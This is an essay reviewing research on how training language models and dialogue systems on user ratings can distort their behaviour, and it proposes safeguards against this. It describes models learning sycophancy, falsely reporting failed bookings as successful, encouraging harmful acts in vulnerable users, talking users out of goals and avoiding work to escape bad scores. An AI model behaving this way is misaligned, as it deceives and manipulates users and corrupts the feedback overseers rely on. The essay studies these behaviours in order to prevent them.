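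The researchers also asked 16 people to use SlugBot for 20 to 30 minutes and write about the experience. People with little experience of Alexa tended to overestimate what SlugBot could do and were more disappointed. One participant complained that SlugBot had set expectations very high by saying "I can talk to you about things you are interested in". Bowden and colleagues suggest that the apologies may temper expectations while the opening line raises them too high, and they propose that SlugBot say it is still learning. Khadpe and colleagues suggested a similar remedy after their travel experiment.

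SlugBot's designers decided what it said about itself, so this is an example of people managing users' expectations. It is also unclear whether the apologies worked, since nobody compared SlugBot with a version that didn't apologise, and some participants found them tedious. But the study does show that a popular system can collect enough ratings to learn to make such a remark. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52, so about 800 conversations with each of two openings would be enough to detect the 0.215-point gain in the earlier worked example. SlugBot had that many conversations every five days.

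### Language models that learned from real users

Language models write their own replies, so training can change any of their wording. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained one on its users' reactions. People who chat with Meta AI can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward. They randomly assigned users to versions trained with different weights on the heart predictions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

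| Weight of the predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you." The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

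This is the best evidence from real users that training on their reactions can raise a score while the service gets worse, at least as measured by the helpfulness model. The 28% increase is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain (p = 0.034) because the test treats every prompt as independent, even though one person can send many.

However, the model learned about tone and timing, and Han and colleagues did not ask users what they expected. A cheerful tone might raise expectations, and an early goodbye might discourage users from asking for more, but these are only guesses. The training also rewarded each reply separately, which weakens the incentive to set expectations early.

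In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). The company began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

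Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The ratings therefore failed to reveal that the model flattered users by validating their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, but OpenAI does not report that it also began to describe its own abilities differently. OpenAI also does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unclear whether training on ratings caused even the flattery.

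Cursor, which makes programming software, trained its Composer model on live interactions with users, and part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to their code. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward. This resembles a system that chooses when to be rated more than one that changes the user's standard, because a user who gets a question instead of a bad edit has one less thing to mark down.

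### Simulated users and the booking that always fails

The closest result comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they retrained the model on the conversations that had received especially good or bad feedback. Each conversation had one or two exchanges. The model at first behaved almost entirely well in most settings, but it learned harmful behaviors within a few rounds.

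| Setting | What the model learned to do | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Encourage violence, theft or drug use | The user's feeling of support |
| Political questions | Agree strongly, even with extreme views | The user's feeling of being right |
| Booking | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded | The user's belief about the result |
| Booking | Question whether the trip was a good idea | What the user wanted |
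| Advice on a risky act | Leave out the drawbacks | What the user did next |

The first two habits are flattery and the third is deception. Raising doubts about the trip is the closest to expectation management. In the booking setting, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to give bad feedback if the model admitted it. In one of the researchers' examples, the model asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. A user who decides to stay at home no longer minds that there is no ticket. The booking failed whatever the model said, so that part of the system's quality stayed the same, but the user's standard for judging it changed. When the researchers filtered the lies out of the training data, the model used this subtler method instead.

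Still, the model changed the user's goal, which is different from changing how well the user expects the system to perform. If an assistant plays down its abilities, the user still wants the ticket but is less sure of getting it.

In the setting with risky acts, simulated users who went ahead with the act enjoyed it and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to say things early on that raised later ratings by changing the user, much as a modest opening would. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the model did not become significantly more harmful than in short ones.

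They also tested whether the model could treat users differently. In one version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users harmfully while behaving properly with the rest. It could recognise them from descriptions of their character, such as being easily convinced. A model that can do this could also learn to be modest with some users and boastful with others, as in the previous section's example.

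The main weakness is that the users are simulated, so their responses depend on their designers and the underlying models. The experiment also neither set nor measured the users' expectations of the assistant's quality. It shows that if changing a user's state of mind can raise ratings, training can produce a system that does so, but it cannot show how strong this effect is in real people.

### Caution and overclaiming

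A policy that had learned to lower expectations would probably hedge more after training, or say more often that a task was difficult. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives one sign of growing caution. It prints replies from models that had exploited flaws in a learned reward and labels some of them overly cautious, including refusals to discuss self-harm or violence. But a refusal replaces the answer instead of lowering the user's expectations of it, as a disclaimer would. The reward also came from a model of people's preferences, so these examples are only weak evidence about what a policy would learn from users' own ratings.

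Other evidence points towards overclaiming, in which a model is rewarded for making its results seem better than they are. In the booking setting, training on feedback made the model stop admitting errors and start reporting bookings that did not exist. Williams and colleagues also cite Wen and others (2024), who found that training on human judgements can lead language models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and programming questions.

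A system that overstates its results may still lower expectations by calling the task hard. "This was a tricky one, but I've booked your flight" lowers the user's standard and, if the booking failed, also overstates the result. Counting hedging words would detect the first habit and checking the booking would detect the second, so a study of only one habit could miss that they occur together.

### The experiment that would settle it

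A suitable experiment would give people a task with a checkable result, such as finding a flight that meets five conditions in a fixed database. Two language-model policies would learn from users' final ratings. One would write all of the system's turns, including the opening ones. The other would start with a fixed, accurate description of what the system can do and control only the later turns.

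A third policy would also write its own opening, but it would be rewarded for the number of conditions that the chosen flight meets. If its opening also became modest, modesty might be helping users, perhaps by making them state their wishes more clearly. Each policy would need several training runs, because a single run can settle on an opening by chance.

After training, the researchers would freeze the policies and recruit new users. They would place the opening that the first policy had learned in front of the second policy's later turns, and compare this combination with the second policy as trained. Both groups of users would then get the same service, except where the opening changed how they wrote. The researchers would measure three things:

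- *Expectation:* right after the opening, users say how many of the five conditions they think the flight will meet. Only a random half should get this question, because it may itself affect the rating.
- *Quality:* the researchers count how many conditions the flight actually meets and how many turns the search took. Outside readers also judge the later turns without seeing the opening.
- *Rating:* users answer the same question as in training.

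These are the main patterns that could appear when the learned opening replaces the fixed one:

| Expectation | Quality | Rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Same | Higher | The policy learned to be modest |
| Higher | Same | Higher | The policy learned to boast |
| Same | Higher | Higher | The opening improved the service |
| Same | Same | Higher | Flattery, charm or something else |

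By the previous section's calculation, about 500 users per group would be enough to detect a gain like the one in its worked example. Training would probably take many more dialogues than that.

Even the first two patterns would leave some doubt, because users may also like a modest opening for its own sake. The researchers could check this by showing another group the learned opening and then the system's true success rate before the search begins. If the gain in ratings disappears, it probably came from expectations. The researchers would also have to ask these users what they expect after seeing the figure, because people may not fully accept it, as happened with the Scheduling Assistant.

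If the first policy learned no such opening, it could be because such openings don't raise ratings, or because training was too short for the policy to learn one. The researchers could tell these apart by writing a modest and a boastful opening and testing both on users. If either raises ratings, the incentive exists and the training was too short.

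## Which safeguards keep expectations out of the reward?

Until somebody runs that experiment, a team that trains a system on users' ratings can't rule out that the system will learn to manage expectations. The team's safeguards have to deal with both the expectations users bring with them, from advertising, a model's name or earlier systems, and those the policy creates through what it says.

A safeguard can control for one source of expectations but not another. For example, randomly assigning users to policies evens out the expectations they arrive with, but not those that a policy creates during its conversations.

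### Fixed introductions and hidden names

A fixed introduction is a description of the system that the team writes and every user reads before the first turn. It does not erase what users already believe. For example, people who read that the Scheduling Assistant was 50% accurate still expected 68%. The introduction is better at limiting the policy's influence on expectations, because the policy no longer chooses the first thing users hear. However, the policy can still say "This may be difficult" in its next turn. The team also has to keep the introduction up to date, because if training raises the success rate from 70% to 85%, a text that still gives 70% understates it.

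Hiding a model's name removes the expectations attached to that name, but not what people expect of AI systems in general. Morabito and colleagues, whose framing experiment used false model names, recommend either hiding names or measuring expectations. They add that hiding a name works only if users can't recognise the model from its replies. A company can't hide its brand from customers, but comparing versions only requires hiding which version they are using. Hiding the name doesn't remove expectations that the policy itself creates. A policy that is free to introduce itself as "the new, improved version" can also undo the hiding.

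### Measuring expectations before use

*SUXES* (Turunen, Hakulinen and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for recording what people expect of systems that use speech, sometimes alongside keys or gestures. Participants first see an introduction to the main features that doesn't explain how to operate them. They then read nine statements, such as "Speech input is quick to use", which cover speed, pleasantness, clarity, freedom from errors, robustness, ease of learning, naturalness, usefulness and future use. For each statement, they mark on a seven-step scale the lowest level they would accept and the level they desire, above which they see no point in improvement. After using the system, they mark the level they perceived.

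The method compares the perceived level with both earlier answers. If a user would accept a 3, desires a 6 and perceives a 5, the system is 2 steps above the acceptable level and 1 step below the desired one. In a 26-person study of a media centre, spoken commands exceeded users' expectations, while gestures fell below the acceptable level. Developers can use such results to decide what to improve first.

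These differences are not ratings with the effect of expectations removed. In the linear model with *c* = −0.35, a service of quality 3.5 gets 3.675 from a user who expects 3 and 3.325 from one who expects 4, a difference of 0.35. Subtracting each user's expectation from their rating gives 0.675 and −0.675, a difference of 1.35. The subtraction has made the score almost four times as sensitive to expectations. A correction should remove only the part of the rating that the expectation caused:

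adjusted rating = s − c(e − 3.5)

This gives 3.5 for both users. The 3.5 in the formula is a reference expectation, and any fixed value would make the two ratings equal. To use the formula, a team must estimate *c*, which it can do by randomly giving users descriptions that promise more or less. It must also ask users what they think they will get. SUXES asks only what they would accept and what they desire, and someone who would accept a 3 and desires a 6 may anticipate a 4.

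The policy can't influence an answer that users give before its first turn, so a team can safely adjust ratings for that answer. The adjustment corrects for differences between groups of users and removes some of the random variation in ratings. However, it doesn't remove the policy's incentive to lower expectations. If a modest opening then lowers every user's expectation by one point, the adjusted rating still rises by 0.35.

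Asking about expectations can also change the ratings. In field experiments, Ofir and Simonson (2007, *The effect of stating expectations on customer satisfaction and shopping experience*) found that customers who stated their expectations before shopping judged the same performance more negatively than customers who had not. The question apparently made them focus on what went wrong. Ofir and Simonson (2001, *In search of negative customer feedback*) found that merely knowing they would have to evaluate a service made people rate it lower. Neither article is about dialogue systems, but participants in a SUXES study both state their expectations and know that they are evaluating the system.

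Political scientists have a similar problem with surveys. In *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) explain that a question asked before a treatment can change how people react to it, while the treatment can change the answer to a question asked afterwards. One design they analyse randomly places the question before or after the treatment. They show that even this design needs further assumptions to determine how the treatment's effect varies between people. A dialogue team can use a simpler method: ask a random tenth of users about their expectations before the first turn and compare their ratings with everyone else's. But the team can then adjust only that tenth of the ratings for expectations.

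### The trap of asking too late

Suppose a team asks users what they expect after the system's opening turn, and adjusts the ratings for the answers. This looks like a way to remove the effect of a disclaimer. The following influences are at work:

- opening turn → expectation → rating
- opening turn → service → rating
- user's temperament → expectation
- user's temperament → rating

The expectation now depends partly on the policy and partly on the user's temperament. In an invented example, half the users are cheerful. They expect more than the others and give higher ratings whatever happens. A modest opening lowers everyone's expectation by a point but doesn't change anyone's rating.

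| | Plain opening | Modest opening |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful users' expectation after the opening | 5 | 4 |
| Cheerful users' rating | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Other users' expectation after the opening | 4 | 3 |
| Other users' rating | 3.5 | 3.5 |

To adjust for expectations, the team compares users who expect the same rating. Among those who expect a 4, the users who saw the modest opening are the cheerful ones, who give 4.0, and the users who saw the plain opening are the others, who give 3.5. The modest opening therefore seems to add half a point. Using the adjusted score as the reward would create an incentive for modesty that the raw ratings did not. If the team had asked about expectations before the first turn, cheerful users would have said 5 and the others 4 in both groups, and the comparison would have correctly shown no difference.

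Adjusting for something measured after the treatment can distort results in real data too. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, told a random half of their participants that Donald Trump had named a state judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. The researchers then adjusted for how far participants thought the judge's politics were from their own, which they had measured after giving the information. The effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer significant. Among participants who saw the judge as politically close, the information seemed to raise support by 0.26. The information had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without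 it.

Adjusting for the later expectation also means estimating only the part of the opening's effect on the rating that does not pass through expectations, rather than the whole effect. A team may well want to use that part as the reward, but it needs an accurate estimate of *c* to isolate it. Suppose the true *c* is −0.35. If cheerful users bias the team's estimate to −0.20, the policy still gains 0.15 for each point by which it lowers expectations. With an estimate of −0.50, it would instead gain 0.15 for each point by which it raises them.

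Morabito and colleagues suggest collecting expectations with a short questionnaire alongside the rating. If users fill it in after the dialogue, the whole dialogue may have influenced their answers, so it is too late to use them to adjust the ratings. Answers given after the system's opening are still useful as a warning. If users are randomly assigned to an old or a new policy, and those with the new one expect less after its opening even though it isn't worse at the task, the new policy may have learned to understate its abilities.

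### Other raters and other measures

Outside raters do not share the user's history with other systems. Ultes and colleagues recommended expert ratings after studying a bus information line, and they consider these ratings good enough for improving dialogues automatically. But experts hear the same disclaimers as callers. Because the experts were told to take the caller's point of view, a conscientious expert might even lower her standard when the system asks the caller to.

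A team could cut the system's remarks about itself from the recordings before experts hear them. But then the experts couldn't credit honest warnings that helped the caller, and some dialogues would no longer make sense.

It is also unclear how much of users' satisfaction the experts capture. The correlation of 0.66 between the experts' and users' scores may overstate their agreement, because every dialogue started at 5 in both sets and the score could at first only go down. When Ultes and colleagues trained programs on the experts' scores and tested them on the users', the programs correctly predicted about 34% of the users' scores, averaged over the five possible values, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from users' expectations, which the team wants to exclude, and some from annoyances that only a caller notices.

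In a paired comparison, a person says which of two dialogues or replies is better. If they judge both by the same standard, a high or low standard affects both equally. In the linear model with *c* = −0.35, a user who expects 3 gives 3.675 to a service of quality 3.5 and 3.945 to one of quality 3.7. A user who expects 4 gives them 3.325 and 3.595. Both users rate the better service 0.27 points higher. But if the first user rates only the worse service and the second rates only the better one, the worse service gets the higher rating, 3.675 against 3.595.

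Comparisons by one person therefore work well against outside expectations if the systems' names are hidden, because users may hold each named system to a different standard. They work only partly against expectations that the policy sets through its own replies. "This is a hard question" may make a reader more lenient towards both replies, but "I often make mistakes" concerns only the system that wrote it, so it can still affect the comparison. Comparisons also take users more time, show only which reply is better, and are difficult to arrange for whole conversations, where the order of the systems matters and has to be counterbalanced.

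Measured task results do not depend on the user's standard. For example, a program can check whether a flight exists and meets the user's conditions. Expectations can then affect the score only by changing how people use the system. For this reason, Morabito and colleagues consider what people produce with a model a more robust measure than their ratings of it, although their experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the model's description on what people produced.

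The policy can still change the user's task. In the booking experiment with simulated users, a model learned to question whether the trip was a good idea. To catch this, a team has to record what users want before the system speaks. Many conversations also have no checkable result, and a checkable result may not reflect what users like. In one of Turunen and colleagues' studies, 38 people entered addresses into a mobile phone route planner. Speech performed better than predictive text, but people were more interested in using predictive text in future.

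### Language models as judges

A language model can score thousands of dialogues cheaply, and bad experiences with earlier chatbots don't influence its scores. But it may have learned other models' reputations from its training data. *BiasScope* (2026) lists the effect of well-known model names among the biases to look for in such judges.

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts that the three had written. Claude chose its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time when the posts had no names on them. This rose to 60% with the correct names and fell to 18.5% when Claude's posts carried Gemini's name. In that last condition, ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's name, which may also have contributed to the fall. Scores for particular qualities,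 such as coherence, moved by at most 12 percentage points. The posts covered only ten topics, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

A label can change a rating even when it doesn't name a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten language models to rate sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a common list. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had picked it. For research proposals, the overall score rose by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, and the feasibility score fell.

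Model judges can still favour their own answers when the labels are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all the answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked it. Revealing the true names reduced this advantage by about 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues found no such preference for unlabelled sets of ingredients, after allowing for the quality of the sets and leaving out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The results probably differ because full answers contain a model's style and medical opinions, while the ingredients came in fixed wording.

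These biases matter most when a team compares different companies' models. When the team trains a single policy, every reply comes from the same model, so a bonus for the model's name is roughly constant and favours no particular reply. A judge's preference for its own style can still affect training, because the policy can learn to imitate that style. Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families.

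None of these three experiments tested whether a modest or boastful remark inside a reply sways the judge. Such a remark might, because *BiasScope* also lists a tendency to score a text differently when told it is a revised version. A policy might therefore earn a higher reward by writing "I've double-checked this". A team can test its judge by adding such sentences to finished replies and checking whether the scores change.

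### Changing what training rewards

The safeguards so far change how a team collects or corrects scores, but a team can also limit what the policy learns from those scores. A fixed opening turn does this for one turn. The team can also mark every sentence in which the system describes its ability or the task's difficulty, and give those sentences no credit for the final rating. This applies the earlier idea of removing one path from the objective. Outside expectations still affect the ratings, and the marking will miss subtler remarks, such as "I'll see whether I can find one". If a disclaimer still appears and raises the rating, the other turns get undeserved credit. The policy also can't learn from users' ratings which honest explanations they find helpful.

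A separate reward for accurate self-description could fill that gap. Suppose the system says before each task that it will succeed with probability *p*. The team later records the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and subtracts (p − o)² from the reward. If the true chance of success is *t*, the average penalty is

(p − t)² + t(1 − t)

which is smallest when the system states the true chance.

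Subtracting this penalty from the rating is not enough to make the system honest. Suppose that each 10 percentage points of understatement lowers the user's expectation by 0.4 points and so raises the rating by 0.14. For an understatement *d*, written as a fraction, and a penalty with weight *w*, the net gain is 1.4d − wd², which is largest at d = 0.7/w. Even with a weight of 7, the system does best by understating its chances by 10 percentage points, because a small understatement raises the rating by more than the penalty subtracts. The reward for the forecast should therefore depend only on its accuracy, not on the rating.

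The accuracy reward must also not reach the later turns, because it could teach the system to predict failure and then fail on purpose. Doing so brings the penalty to zero, while a system that succeeds 70% of the time and predicts a 70% chance of success has an average penalty of 0.21. The method also needs tasks with a checkable outcome and users who understand percentages.

Finally, a team can ask for a rating a day or a week later, when users have found out whether the ticket was valid or the advice worked. This protects well against false claims of success, but less well against lowered expectations. If a user's standard has moved halfway back by the time she answers, half of the rating gain from a modest opening remains. Expectations she formed elsewhere may also persist, or change if she tries another assistant in the meantime. Follow-up ratings also slow learning, and the few people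 who reply may not be typical.

### A procedure for a team that must use ratings

1. Write a fixed opening that gives the system's measured success rate on the kind of task users bring. Test what people expect after reading it, update it with each release, and don't tell users which version they have.
2. Record what the user wants before the system's first turn, and check the result wherever possible. Let the checked result make up most of the reward, and use the rating for what it can't cover.
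3. Ask a random tenth of users what they expect before the first turn. Adjust for these answers only, and compare this group's ratings with the others' to see whether the question itself changes them.
4. Give the system's statements about its own ability no credit for ratings. If it makes forecasts, reward those for accuracy alone.
5. Decide in advance how to count dialogues without a rating, so that the policy can't gain by driving away dissatisfied users.
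6. Before each release, assign users at random to the old and new policies at the same time. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 600 ratings per policy. Ask another random group, whose ratings don't count, what they expect after the first few turns.
7. Have outside raters compare dialogues from both policies with the remarks about ability removed. If users' ratings have risen but neither the task results nor these comparisons have improved, read the dialogues for changes in what the system says about itself, and keep the old policy until the rise has an explanation.
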